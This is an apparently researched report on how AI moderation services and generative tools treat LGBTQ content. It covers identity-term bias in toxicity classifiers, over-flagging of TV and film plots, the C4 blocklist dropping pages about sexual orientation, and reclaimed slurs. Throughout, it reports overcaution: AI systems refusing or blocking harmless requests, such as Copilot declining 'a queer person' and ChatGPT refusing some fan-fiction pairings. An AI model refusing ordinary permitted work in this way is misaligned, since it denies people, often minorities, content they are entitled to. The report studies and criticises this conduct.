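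For most groups, the audit reports how well each service ranked hateful texts above harmless ones, on a scale where 50% is no better than chance. The team calculated each score by mixing texts about one group with an equal number from the whole collection. On ToxiGen, Microsoft scored 71% for texts about women and 49% for texts about LGBTQ people. Amazon, Google and Perspective also scored 17 to 19 points lower for texts about LGBTQ people than for texts about women, while OpenAI scored slightly higher.

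To test whether the identity terms themselves were responsible, the team changed only those terms in each sentence, replacing "gay" with "straight", for example. LGBTQ terms raised the score in every service. The average difference for "gay" was 0.24, enough to move a sentence from 0.3 to over 0.5. The broader label "LGBTQ+" added only 0.05, and terms for Latino people usually scored lower than terms for white people. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

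The researchers then read about 2,000 of the mistakes, along with an estimate of how much each word contributed to the score. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 15% to 27% of the false positives from four of the services, but only 6% of Perspective's, which suggests that Jigsaw's work on the problem had some effect. Another 6% to 9% were counter-speech, meaning replies that oppose hatred and often quote it. Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use with affection, appeared among the false positives of three services. Among the hateful texts that the services missed, 19% to 28% were implicit, and others referred to a group by a name the service didn't recognize. Words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered scores.

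The human judgements behind these percentages are uncertain. The readers decided that up to 13% of the supposed false positives were hateful, and they couldn't decide about a similar share. But identity terms also raised scores in the word-swapping test, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what is hateful.

### Why loosening the filter is not enough

A filter that relies on identity terms will flag people who use those terms harmlessly and miss people who express hatred without them. Raising the threshold reduces only the first kind of error. Suppose a filter gives an openly abusive post 0.95, a reply condemning a slur it quotes 0.80, "I am a gay man" 0.60 and a coded claim of racial inferiority 0.30. A threshold of 0.5 flags the first three texts. At 0.9, the filter releases the two harmless ones, but it still misses the coded claim and would now also miss open abuse that scored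 0.85. No threshold can catch the coded claim without also flagging the two harmless texts, because the filter scores them higher.

Some of the audit's errors came from badly placed thresholds. Perspective ranked ToxiGen's texts fairly well, scoring 83% on a scale where 50% is chance, yet it missed three quarters of the hateful ones. A lower threshold would have caught more of them. Microsoft's service ranked texts about LGBTQ people no better than chance, so moving its threshold would only have reduced one kind of error by increasing the other.

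A looser filter also exposes people to more abuse, and the groups whose posts are wrongly blocked are often the ones that want protection. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ respondents were more likely than others to call a random comment from Reddit, Twitter or 4chan toxic. A gay user can reasonably want a site to publish "I am a gay man" and also remove more of the abusive replies.

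Hiding identity terms from the classifier, which Garg and colleagues call "blindness", would give "gay" and "straight" the same score. It would not help with coded hatred, which often contains no identity terms. It could also stop the classifier from distinguishing an attack on a minority from an attack on another group, a distinction that many hate policies require.

A classifier needs better examples or more information about the situation to correct the order. Hartmann and colleagues argue that any successor to Perspective should take into account who is speaking, who is being addressed and what came before. With that information, a filter could tell a drag queen teasing a friend from a stranger abusing her. But the site would have to collect and keep more personal data, possibly including its users' sexuality. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and note that it would affect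 the people least able to bear the risk.

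## Queer characters and other film and television content in moderation services

Researchers mostly tested Perspective on comments, tweets and single sentences. Fiction is a harder test, because an ordinary television episode can contain a murder, a threat and a love scene and still suit a teenage audience. In 2023, during a Hollywood writers' strike that was partly about AI, American researchers tested how much popular television OpenAI's moderation service would accept.

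Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing GPT’s Content Moderation Guardrails*, studied the first season of 100 popular shows, a total of 1,392 episodes. For each episode, they collected up to three summaries from Wikipedia and the film and television database IMDb, ranging from one sentence to a scene-by-scene account. They removed most of the characters' names to make a language model less likely to recognise the show. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write a script from each of the 3,309 summaries, and ran both summaries and scripts through the moderation service. They also tested 81 real scripts. Because the service could score the same text differently each time, they submitted each generated script 20 times and each real one 60 times.

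The service flagged 69.1% of the real scripts, 18.6% of GPT-3.5's and 17.2% of GPT-4's. It flagged half of the real scripts from episodes rated TV-PG, meaning they may be unsuitable only for younger children, and 71% of those from episodes rated TV-14. The TV-PG figure is probably based on few scripts, since the 81 real scripts were spread over three ratings. The summaries usually received fewer flags than the scripts the models wrote from them.

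Length may explain some of the gap between real and generated scripts. A real script has about 11,700 words, while the models' scripts averaged fewer than 600 in the team's trials. The models may also have toned the stories down.

Violence was the main reason for flags. The shows with the largest share of flagged GPT-3.5 scripts were *Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow*, four of which are about superheroes. OpenAI's definition of violence, already in force at the time, was broad enough to cover a script with a fatal fight. Mahomed and colleagues call the result over-moderation. That is a reasonable criticism by the standards of television audiences, but it applies mostly to the policy, because the classifier was often applying the rule as written.

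The team also looked for differences between social groups, using tags that IMDb users had attached to episodes. The tagged episodes were too few to give a clear answer, and the groupings were rough. For example, the "Christian" group included episodes tagged "christmas tree", and the "straight" group included episodes tagged "wife murders her husband".

### Five services and nine groups

Three members of that team then worked on a much larger audit, *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024), which tested Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation API, Google Cloud's text moderation, Meta's Llama Guard and Anthropic's Claude. Because Claude is a general-purpose model, the researchers gave it a short sample moderation prompt that Anthropic had published. The prompt's instructions were to block hate speech, explicit sexual content,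 the promotion of violence and "harmful misinformation or conspiracy theories".

Proebsting and colleagues used seven datasets. Four together contain 543,859 short texts: online comments released by Jigsaw, template phrases such as "hug gay", posts from a white supremacist forum, and tweets. The other three together contain 23,722 mostly longer texts: OpenAI's 2022 dataset, film plots, and television synopses. The researchers call the longer texts "generative AI" data, but people wrote the plots and synopses for Wikipedia and two film databases. The plots and synopses stand in for stories a writer might ask a model to produce.

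Each text could belong to none, one or several of nine groups: women, men, Christian, non-Christian, straight, LGBT, white, non-white and disability. Human readers had already labeled Jigsaw's comments by identity, and each template contained an identity term. For the forum posts, tweets and OpenAI's dataset, the team searched for neutral terms and slurs from lists it built largely from Wikipedia. For films and television, it relied mainly on Wikipedia categories and IMDb tags, so a film counted as LGBT if editors had listed it as LGBT-related, regardless of its cast.

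The team checked the word search against the human labels on Jigsaw's comments and found it 99% accurate for LGBT and 99.8% for straight. Those figures are less impressive than they look, because human readers had marked only 1,428 of the 445,293 comments as about straight people. A search that found none of these comments would still have been about 99.7% accurate for straight.

### The speech suppression ratio

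Proebsting and colleagues define speech suppression as a group's false positive rate divided by the false positive rate for the whole dataset, so a value of 1 means no difference. Suppose a service wrongly flags 40 of 1,000 harmless plots (4%), including 6 of the 100 about LGBT characters (6%). Speech suppression is then 6 divided by 4, or 1.5, which means the service wrongly flags harmless LGBT plots one and a half times as often as harmless plots overall.

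The ratio can be used to compare a strict service with a lenient one, but it doesn't show how often either makes mistakes. A service with rates of 60% and 40% would also have a ratio of 1.5, and a writer would find it almost unusable.

Every group can have a ratio above 1 at once, because the overall rate includes texts that belong to no group. This happened with OpenAI's flags on the longer texts, where the lowest of the nine ratios was 1.51.

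Perspective and Google return scores instead of a simple flag. For these services, the team took each harmless text's highest category score and divided the group's median by the median for all harmless texts. This ratio can differ sharply from one based on flags, because a median describes a typical text, while wrong flags come from the texts with the highest scores. OpenAI's service returns both scores and flags. On the longer texts, its ratio for LGBT content was 0.25 by scores and 1.64 by flags. A typical LGBT text scored far lower than a typical text overall, but an unusually large share of LGBT texts still crossed the threshold for a flag.

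### Results for LGBT content

The table gives the ratios for LGBT and straight content. A ratio above 1 means more wrong flags, or higher scores on harmless text, than for the dataset as a whole.

| Service | Short texts: LGBT | Short texts: straight | Longer texts: LGBT | Longer texts: straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective (scores) | 1.58 | 1.24 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Google (scores) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.23 | 0.82 |
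| OpenAI (scores) | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| OpenAI (flags) | 1.35 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 1.98 |
| Llama Guard (flags) | 1.42 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Claude (flags) | 0.92 | 0.65 | 1.32 | 0.71 |

On short texts, LGBT content did worse than straight content in every row. On longer texts, it did worse with four of the services but better with OpenAI's, by either measure, though the margin of error for OpenAI's flags is wide enough that the two groups may not differ there. OpenAI's service flagged about 5% of the harmless LGBT texts in the collection of longer texts, compared with about 3% of all harmless texts.

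OpenAI's ratio of 1.35 on short texts greatly understates the problem with real comments. Nearly half of the harmless LGBT texts were template phrases, and the service flagged only about 1% of those. OpenAI had trained its classifier on similar templates, which probably helped. The published ratio implies that the service flagged 27% of the harmless LGBT texts on average, so it must have flagged roughly half of those that weren't templates, nearly all of them online comments. By comparison, it flagged about 22% of Jigsaw's harmless comments overall.

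But many of those comments were probably not friendly to LGBT people. A comment is assigned to a group if it is about that group, regardless of who wrote it or what it says. The team read 50 of the short texts, drawn from all groups, that OpenAI's service had wrongly flagged, and judged that 23 contained biased speech against a named group. The dataset's labellers had not considered these texts toxic, but a provider could reasonably want to flag some of them, which makes them very different from a gay teenager's story that a filter rejects.

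For individual datasets, Proebsting and colleagues report the group with the highest ratio and the number of wrong flags behind it. These are some of the cases in which that group was LGBT:

| Texts | Service | LGBT ratio | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that labellers did not consider insults | OpenAI | 2.29 | 6,081 |
| Template phrases | OpenAI | 3.59 | 79 |
| OpenAI's 2022 dataset | Llama Guard | 2.84 | 16 |
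| Medium-length television synopses, up to TV-PG | Claude | 4.02 | 3 |
| Film plots, up to PG | OpenAI | 2.43 | 1 |

The film and television results bear most directly on whose stories a filter rejects, but they rest on the fewest cases. The most extreme number in the audit, a ratio of 78 for Christian content in short television synopses, comes from a single wrong flag among 64 harmless texts. One more or one fewer flag would change that ratio greatly.

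The templates are better evidence that the words themselves matter, because the rest of the phrase stays the same. OpenAI's flags gave ratios of 3.59 for LGBT terms, 1.83 for straight terms and almost zero for the other seven groups. Words for any sexual orientation seem to have still affected the flags after OpenAI's training had removed most of the effect for race, religion and disability. Even so, the ratio of 3.59 compares flag rates of only roughly 1% and 0.3%.

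### Men, straight couples and everyone else

In the longer texts, LGBT content had the second-lowest ratio of the nine groups with OpenAI's flags, just above Christian content. Men had the highest ratio, 5.05, followed by non-Christian content at 4.35. Claude also had its highest ratio for men, and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless longer texts about them.

The ratio for men is partly a result of how the team combined the datasets. The audit's counts imply that OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 14% of the harmless texts in OpenAI's own dataset, 7% of the film plots and only 0.3% of the short television synopses. Nearly half of the texts about men came from OpenAI's dataset, compared with 7% of the LGBT texts. A group with so many texts from the dataset with the highest false positive rate would have a high ratio even if the service treated all groups alike within each dataset.

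The team used regression to estimate the effect of LGBT content while holding constant a text's length, whether it contained a slur, and whether it came from the short or the longer collection. They did not control for which individual dataset it came from. With these controls, LGBT content had about 1.7 times the odds of a wrong flag from OpenAI's service and twice the odds from Llama Guard. Claude showed no significant difference.

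Proebsting and colleagues conclude that services suppress speech about every group except straight people and Christians. This is a fair summary overall, but there are exceptions. OpenAI's service was somewhat more likely to wrongly flag Christian content than text about no group, and both it and Llama Guard were less likely to wrongly flag content about disability. Non-Christian content was the only category that all five services were more likely to wrongly flag than text about no group.

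The comparison groups also differ in ways that have little to do with identity. The "straight" films were American romantic comedies that did not appear on the LGBT lists. The "men" group included films about kings, who often go to war, and the "non-Christian" group included films about Satanism and voodoo as well as Islam and Judaism. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the extra flags to identity alone because the films' plots differ.

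On the longer texts, the false positive rate fell for all three services that gave a simple yes or no, from about 20% to 3% for OpenAI, from 20% to 6% for Llama Guard and from 60% to 8% for Claude. Proebsting and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia and IMDb summaries, which are mild in tone, were easier to judge than heated online comments, so the drop doesn't mean that the services handle fiction well. Most services were otherwise more likely to wrongly flag longer texts.

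Claude's 60% also depends on its instructions. A comment that promotes a conspiracy theory without insulting anyone could be harmless under the dataset's toxicity labels, but Anthropic's sample prompt included an instruction to block it.

### Why the services flagged these texts

Three of the services name the category behind a flag or score, so the team could compare reasons. Disability-related content was more likely than other content to trigger the self-harm category, and non-Christian content was more likely to trigger the hate category. Both LGBT and straight content triggered the sexual category more often than text with no link to identity, which gives limited support to the common suspicion that filters treat only queer relationships as sexual. The "straight" films were romantic comedies, so the services may be reacting to romance and sex in general. The finding can't show how they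 would treat the same love scene with a same-sex couple and with an opposite-sex couple.

Proebsting and colleagues attribute these patterns to stereotypes and to associations between words. Some of the patterns may just reflect what the texts were about. The search terms for disability included "depression", "anxiety" and "ptsd", and a text that mentions depression is more likely than most to discuss self-harm. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged one text in which a person described tattoos that cover old scars. Google's category for religion may account for part of its high ratio for non-Christian content (3.58 on the longer texts), as in the audit that Hartmann led.

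The team also read 50 of the longer texts that each service had wrongly flagged or scored highly. For OpenAI, 29 involved violence and 25 involved sexual content, with some overlap. Many were ordinary crime stories, such as a synopsis in which investigators look for a killer who liquefies his victims' brains.

Llama Guard's mistakes were stranger. The team found no violence, sex, hate, politics, religion or bias in 34 of its 50 texts. In one, a zoologist has a nanny arrested for taking three ducklings from a public park. Llama Guard's instructions prohibited help with crime and violence but allowed discussion of both, so flagging this text was a mistake even under its own policy.

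### Age ratings as the right answer

Because hiring people to label thousands of plots is expensive, Proebsting and colleagues counted a film as harmless if it was rated G, PG or PG-13, and a television episode if it was rated TV-14 or lower. They reasoned that AI companies require users to be at least 13 and that a written summary is unlikely to be more explicit than the film itself. They also ran a stricter version that accepted only PG and below.

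The ratings are a good choice in that they predate the audit, come from outside the AI industry, and reflect a standard that American audiences know. If a story is acceptable for thirteen-year-olds to watch in a cinema, a company should have some reason for stopping an adult from writing a similar one.

But age ratings and harm categories measure different things. A PG-13 film can contain violence that is considered acceptable for teenagers. Flagging the synopsis about the liquefied brains is therefore a false positive by the age rating but correct under OpenAI's definition. Much of what the audit counts as error on film and television is a disagreement between two policies. Proebsting and colleagues partly accept this. They write that companies must set their own norms, and they present the ratings as a way to see how far those norms depart from common ones.

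The ratings are also judgements that people can dispute. If raters gave films with gay couples a stricter rating than similar films with straight couples, some harmless gay stories would receive an R and drop out of the comparison. The audit would miss any wrong flags on them, and the LGBT ratio would probably look better than it should. The audit covers only English-language titles released in the United States. It also leaves out wrong flags on R-rated plots, although Proebsting and colleagues think many of those summaries are harmless.

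The measure also does not count harmful text that a service misses. Perspective had the most even results of the five services, but it missed most of the implied hatred in the audit led by Hartmann.

### From a flag to a blocked writer

Neither audit shows how many writers lost access to a story. In late 2023, ChatGPT responded to flagged text either by adding an orange warning and leaving the text visible, or by showing a red notice and hiding it. The version of the moderation service that developers use doesn't distinguish between the two, so Mahomed and colleagues couldn't tell how many of their flagged scripts a ChatGPT user could still have read. Their conclusion that ChatGPT would block much of popular television goes further than this evidence.

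Outright refusals were rare in the main experiment. The researchers searched GPT-4's 3,309 responses for phrases typical of a refusal and found them in 43, of which 34 still included a script. Some of the 43 cited copyright or length, not content. One included an objection that an episode of *Sex Education* might be too explicit, followed by the script. However, the paper describes frequent refusals when the researchers first tried ChatGPT by hand, and Metaxa, one of the researchers, told Penn Engineering that in many cases the team could not get a script at all. The search could have missed refusals worded differently, and the ChatGPT website may have behaved differently from the version for developers.

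Writers' accounts show effects that a count of flagged content misses. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), researchers asked comedians to use language models and comment on them. One who writes dark material said that the model wouldn't produce any because "it sort of thought I was going to commit suicide". Another argued that writers can moderate the output themselves, since they won't use lines they dislike. These accounts come from a small group and don't show how common the problem is, but they do show people changing or abandoning what they wanted to write.

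### Later services and later tests

Both audits describe services that have since changed. Mahomed and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's moderation model that the company replaced within weeks, and their first checks of its successor showed major differences. Proebsting and colleagues published their first results in September 2024 and presented the study at a conference in November 2025. They list OpenAI's eleven older categories but not the two added in 2024, so their results almost certainly concern the model before the current one, which OpenAI released on 26 September 2024 and described as more accurate. Between the two audits, the score at which OpenAI's service flagged violence fell from about 0.62 to 0.58.

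Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of identity groups on film and television plots with the current services. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* describes a later, related test in which Fasching and Lelkes gave seven moderation systems sentences that combined a group's name with a hateful phrase. The systems agreed more about sexual orientation, race and gender than about education, interests or class. Because the test used hostile sentences, it doesn't show how the services treat harmless stories about the same people.

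In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran transcripts of real therapy sessions through OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma to see how much they would flag. Therapy, like fiction, often requires people to describe violence, sex and self-harm, but the study concerns the setting of a conversation, not the identity of the people in it.

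## Refused prompts for queer people and couples

Proebsting and colleagues tested how moderation services treat stories people had already written. Other complaints come from people who asked an AI product to make something new and were refused, even though they had asked for nothing sexual.

In Autostraddle's *How AI Erases Queer Content*, the neuroscientist Ev Nichols describes asking Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that generated images with OpenAI's DALL-E 3, for a picture of "a queer person". Copilot answered, "Sorry, it looks like I need to chat about something else." Nichols suspects that Copilot's designers blocked the word "queer" because of its history as a slur, even though many people have reclaimed it. The article contains no reply from Microsoft, so this remains a guess.

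In *Gender-Based Filtering in Image Generation*, a 2025 post on OpenAI's community forum, a ChatGPT user describes asking for pictures of couples in the same poses and clothes. According to the user, ChatGPT drew a man and a woman hugging and kissing, and two women hugging and usually kissing, but repeatedly blocked or distorted the scene when both characters were men. OpenAI's moderation guide defines sexual content as content meant to arouse, so blocking a hug would be a mistake by that standard. But the post gives no prompts or counts, and it doesn't separate blocked pictures from distorted ones. Nobody from OpenAI replied before the thread closed automatically.

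The best documented case is an older one, from September 2023. Robertson's article for the technology site The Verge, *ChatGPT doesn't want to write your Stucky fanfic*, reported that the free version of ChatGPT refused to write fan fiction about certain romantic pairings, including "Stucky" (Steve Rogers and Bucky Barnes from the Marvel films), "Destiel" (Dean and Castiel from *Supernatural*) and "Hannigram" (Hannibal Lecter and Will Graham). All six refused pairings that Robertson names are between male characters. But ChatGPT also wrote romances for two male pairings, Kirk and Spock from *Star Trek* and two members of the band BTS. Many of the most popular pairings in fan fiction are between men, so a list of refusals would include many of them even if the characters' sex played no part.

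An OpenAI spokesperson suggested trying GPT-4, the paid version, which refused none of the names. The company declined to say on the record why GPT-3.5, the free version, had refused names or whether the refusals were intentional. The problem doesn't seem to have lasted, since Harding and Wagner (2025) studied queer fan fiction that ChatGPT wrote, including stories set in the world of *Supernatural*.

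### One prompt, different results

For *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) gave 13 queer artists in the United States access to DALL-E 3 and GPT-4 during a five-week study and logged their prompts. Two of the artists entered "a queer person" and made collages from 6 and 18 of the results. They disliked the pictures, which mostly showed thin young people covered in rainbows, but DALL-E 3 did draw what Copilot had refused to draw. Copilot may have had an extra filter, or it may have refused Nichols's prompt by chance.

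Bad luck is a realistic explanation when an image tool blocks a same-sex couple but allows a man and a woman. Another artist entered the single word "intimacy" 24 times. DALL-E 3's moderation rejected five of the attempts, and none of the returned pictures showed a same-sex couple. If a tool blocked affectionate scenes at that rate (21%) no matter who was in them, a user who tried one scene with two men and one with a man and a woman would see only the men blocked about one time in six (0.21 × 0.79). Some of these users will post about it, while users who see the reverse have less reason to.

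The forum user reported repeated blocks, which are harder to explain by luck. At the same 21% rate, three blocks in a row for the men and three successes in a row for the mixed couple would happen by chance about once in 220 tries. The post would have been much stronger evidence if it had included the number of attempts and blocks for each couple.

Across the whole study, DALL-E 3 rejected 401 of 2,092 prompts. Not all of these were innocent requests, because some of the artists wanted erotic images, which providers have separate reasons to restrict. Taylor and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to find the words that best predicted rejection. The top forty include "lgbtqia" and "multigender", but not "queer" or "gay". "Female" predicted rejection and "male" predicted acceptance, which fits the artists' complaint that it was hard to get the tool to draw women.

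The list also contains "banana", "robot" and "milk". One artist made 713 of the attempts, and the team kept repeated prompts in the data, so one person's project could put a word on the list. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not a comprehensive audit.

### How a word blocklist loses pages

Nichols also blames the text that models learn from. One of the simplest ways to clean such text is to discard anything that contains a word on a blocklist. Google's researchers did this when they built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of web pages on which they trained the language model T5. They started from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, an archive of the web, and removed very short pages, placeholder text and pages that were not clearly in English. They also removed every page containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad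 Words", which was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the corpus with and without the blocklist step. The blocklist reduced the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million, a loss of about 8%, but the removed pages held 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks), or 21% of the text. The average removed page was therefore more than three times as long as the average page that stayed. One would expect this when a single match deletes a whole page, because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

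The list includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. If the software treats the "sex" in "same-sex" as a separate word, it removes a page about a vote on same-sex marriage. Dodge and colleagues found legislative discussions of same-sex marriage among the removed pages, along with scientific and medical text. When they sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary, only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual.

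They then searched for words that name a gender, sexual orientation, race or religion, and measured how strongly each was associated with removal. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of the ratio between how often a word appears in removed pages and how often it would if the word and removal were unrelated. If the blocklist removed 8% of all pages but 40% of the pages mentioning some word (an invented figure), the ratio would be 5. Words for sexual orientation had the highest values, including "heterosexual" as well as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", so the blocklist disproportionately removed pages that mentioned any sexual orientation.

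Autostraddle's article lists "gay" among the blocked words. This is probably wrong, because every page containing the word would then have been removed, and there would have been no need to measure how often that happened. Pages that use an unlisted word can still be removed disproportionately if they often contain another word that is on the list.

Many of the lost pages were the kind the blocklist was meant to remove. In samples of 50, Dodge and colleagues judged that 22% of the lost pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless. The rest were sexual or offensive. The margin of error for samples that small is more than ten percentage points either way, but even at the low end, the blocklist would have removed a lot of ordinary writing about gay people. It affected some dialects even more, removing 42% of the pages that a dialect model assigned to African American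 English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English.

Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists to build such collections. They expect models trained on the remaining text to do worse with writing by and about minorities. This prediction about models is plausible, but they measured only the data.

### Where a refusal comes from

C4's blocklist can't explain Copilot's reply to Nichols. A model trained on fewer pages about gay people may write about them badly or fall back on clichés, but the missing text wouldn't make it refuse. The refusal could have come from a filter on the prompt, a filter on the finished answer or the model's training to decline, and the user may see the same message in each case.

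Outsiders can sometimes tell which of these happened. In late 2024, ChatGPT began to stop with an error whenever it was about to write certain people's names, including "David Mayer". Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, noted that the fault affected the ChatGPT apps but not the API, the service through which developers use OpenAI's models. The block was therefore in the apps, not the model. OpenAI confirmed this for one name. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes a spokesperson saying that one of the company's tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and reports that the block on it has ended.

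The fan-fiction refusals look different. Just after refusing a "Hannigram" story, ChatGPT agreed to write about Hannibal and Will Graham falling in love, and introduced the result as "a short Hannigram fanfic". A filter that blocked the name in ChatGPT's answers would have stopped that reply. ChatGPT also accepted some of the refused pairings when Robertson asked later in a conversation, which a fixed list of forbidden words in prompts should have prevented. A trained refusal fits this evidence better. Robertson suggests that GPT-3.5 may have associated some names with explicit stories. ChatGPT had given the chats titles such as "Stucky fanfic not allowed", which made Robertson think that it was applying a ban and not just failing to recognise the names. But ChatGPT generates those titles from the conversation, so they may only describe the refusal. Robertson couldn't tell whether OpenAI's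 staff had imposed a ban or the system had produced one automatically.

An output filter that reacts only to nudity could still block pictures of gay male couples more often, if the image generator draws those men nude more often. In *Exclusive Flux* (2025), Vonderhaar, Taylor and colleagues used a version of Flux, another image generator, to make 160 images for each of 30 prompts. They counted what appeared in the images and did not study refusals. Asked for "a romantic couple", Flux drew a man and a woman in 97% of the images and never drew two men. Across all the prompts, 54.4% of the men in gay couples were partly or fully nude, compared with 14.7% of the men in heterosexual couples.

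Suppose those percentages held for whole pictures, and a filter blocked 30% of the pictures with nudity and 2% of the others. It would block 17% of the pictures of gay couples and 6% of the pictures of heterosexual couples, even though it applied the same rule to both. The image model would have drawn people shirtless when the user asked only for a hug. Nobody has shown that this happened in ChatGPT, which uses a different image model. If it did, the fault would lie in what the model draws, so loosening the filter would be the wrong fix.

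### A test with matched prompts

A fairly cheap experiment could settle whether an image tool treats male couples differently. A researcher writes 50 scenes, such as a hug at a railway station, and submits each one twice, once with two men and once with a man and a woman. Nothing else in the prompt changes. Suppose the results are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Mixed couple allowed | Mixed couple blocked |
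|---|---|---|
| **Two men allowed** | 35 | 2 |
| **Two men blocked** | 10 | 3 |

The tool blocks 13 of 50 scenes when the couple is two men and 5 of the same 50 when it is a man and a woman. It treats both couples alike in 38 scenes, so those scenes can't be used to tell which couple it favours. In 10 of the other 12, it blocks only the version with two men. If the couple's sex made no difference, the tool would be equally likely to block either version in each of those 12 scenes.

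Twelve tosses can fall in 4,096 ways, and 79 of them (66 + 12 + 1) give ten or more heads. The exact two-sided p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction, which is twice 79 divided by 4,096, or about 0.04. Researchers conventionally treat anything below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. If the researcher ignored the matching and compared 13 out of 50 with 5 out of 50, the p-value would be about 0.07. Some scenes are more likely to trigger a block whoever is in them, and matching removes that source of variation.

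The result would still be fragile. If one of the ten scenes had gone the other way, the split would be 9 to 3 and the p-value about 0.15. One scene could easily change on a second attempt. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) made each request to alter a photograph five times and found that refusals could vary between runs. Google's Gemini refused far less often than OpenAI's GPT and was more consistent.

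The researcher should therefore submit every prompt several times, in a new conversation and in random order, and compare the share of blocked attempts within each scene. Counting ten runs of 50 scenes as 500 separate results would overstate the evidence, because the runs repeat the same 50 scenes. The researcher should count distorted pictures separately. Adding scenes with two women would test the forum user's other claim, that ChatGPT treated female couples more leniently than male ones.

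### Studies from 2025 and 2026

No published study appears to have run this test on couples, although people keep making the complaint. Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026) covers a report in which GLAAD, an American advocacy group, lists the wrongful suppression of legitimate LGBTQ content among the harms of AI. QueerAF's *AI systems are censoring queer content and reducing LGBTQIA+ visibility* (2026) claims that AI systems have started blocking the word "queer" because of its history as a slur. It doesn't name any system that does so, and Nichols had offered the same explanation as a guess.

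The evidence that current image generators refuse harmless prompts is better for other groups. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) found that Nano Banana 2, a Google model, returned no image for 21.2% of requests, including 44.0% of those about race and 29.9% of those about religion. For example, the model refused the prompt "Bangladesh's social environment toward women" on all three attempts. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed to return an image for only 0.3% of requests, which suggests that such refusals are avoidable. These figures don't cover sexual orientation, but they make Nichols's experience easier to believe.

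*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested text models with requests for harmful text about people of different sexual orientations. Every model complied most often when the request was about heterosexual people, so a higher refusal rate for gay people here means more protection from abuse. A model could refuse to write insults about gay men and still write a love story about them.

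*LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) asked models to rate how people see a group or to write about a person. GPT refused none of the requests for ratings or keywords about a group. But all the models refused some requests to describe an individual, usually apologising that they could not generalise about people based on their gender or sexual orientation. The researchers suspect that these prompts triggered safeguards against discrimination.

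## Reclaimed slurs and moderation by written policy

"Queer", the word that Copilot may have blocked, has a history as an insult, but many people now use it to describe themselves. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of reclaiming a slur, a distinction it takes from the scholar Robin Jeshion. In pride reclamation, a word such as "queer" becomes an acceptable name for the group. In insular reclamation, members use a word among themselves to show camaraderie, but it remains unacceptable as a name for the group.

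Insular reclamation is especially hard for a filter to handle because the filter usually receives only the text of a post, with no information about who wrote it, who will read it or how well they know each other. If a gay man greets a friend with a slur and a stranger sends the same words as an insult, the filter will normally classify both messages the same way and get one of them wrong.

### The same post from two authors

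Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how much it matters who wrote a post. They collected tweets that used an LGBTQ slur in a possibly harmless way, all by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They replaced each slur with a blank to make 109 templates, such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another [slur] coworker", and filled the blanks with eight different words, from "queer" to slurs that are still taboo.

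Six gender-queer annotators (transgender or non-binary people) judged the texts, with two reading each one. They judged each text twice, first supposing that the author belonged to the group the slur names and then supposing that the author did not. They rated 15.5% of the texts as harmful from an insider and 82.4% as harmful from an outsider. Even from an insider, texts that aimed the slur at somebody else were more likely to be rated harmful.

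The team tested Perspective, a similar classifier called Detoxify, and three language models: GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the harmful posts by insiders, but only 18% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it flagged roughly four in five of the harmless posts, so flagging everything would have worked almost as well. When the annotators judged the posts as if outsiders had written them, GPT-3.5 missed about a third of the harmful ones.

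The choice of slur also explained at least 19% of the variation in the language models' scores, but at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements.

Next, the team told the language models who had written each post and measured the effect with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. When told only that the author was an insider, no model scored above 0.39 on insiders' posts. Adding four worked examples with explanations raised GPT-3.5 to 0.47 and LLaMA 2 to 0.53. Information about the author therefore helped these models little without examples of how to apply it.

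The study's most striking result is that no model's F1 was above 0.24 on texts that made clear an insider had written them, for instance by using the word "us". This result is weaker than it looks, because F1 tends to fall when harmful texts are rare, and the reported recall figures suggest that only about 15 of these 464 texts were harmful. GPT-3.5 seems to have wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless ones, which is very bad but lower than its false-positive rate across the whole study.

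The templates also came from tweets that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic. The error rates therefore apply to posts that a classifier is likely to flag, and would probably be lower for queer people's posts in general.

### Writing the rules into the prompt

A community that wants to allow reclaimed slurs could write a rule saying so. Applying a new rule was expensive with older classifiers. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues point out in *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) that it can require new labels and retraining.

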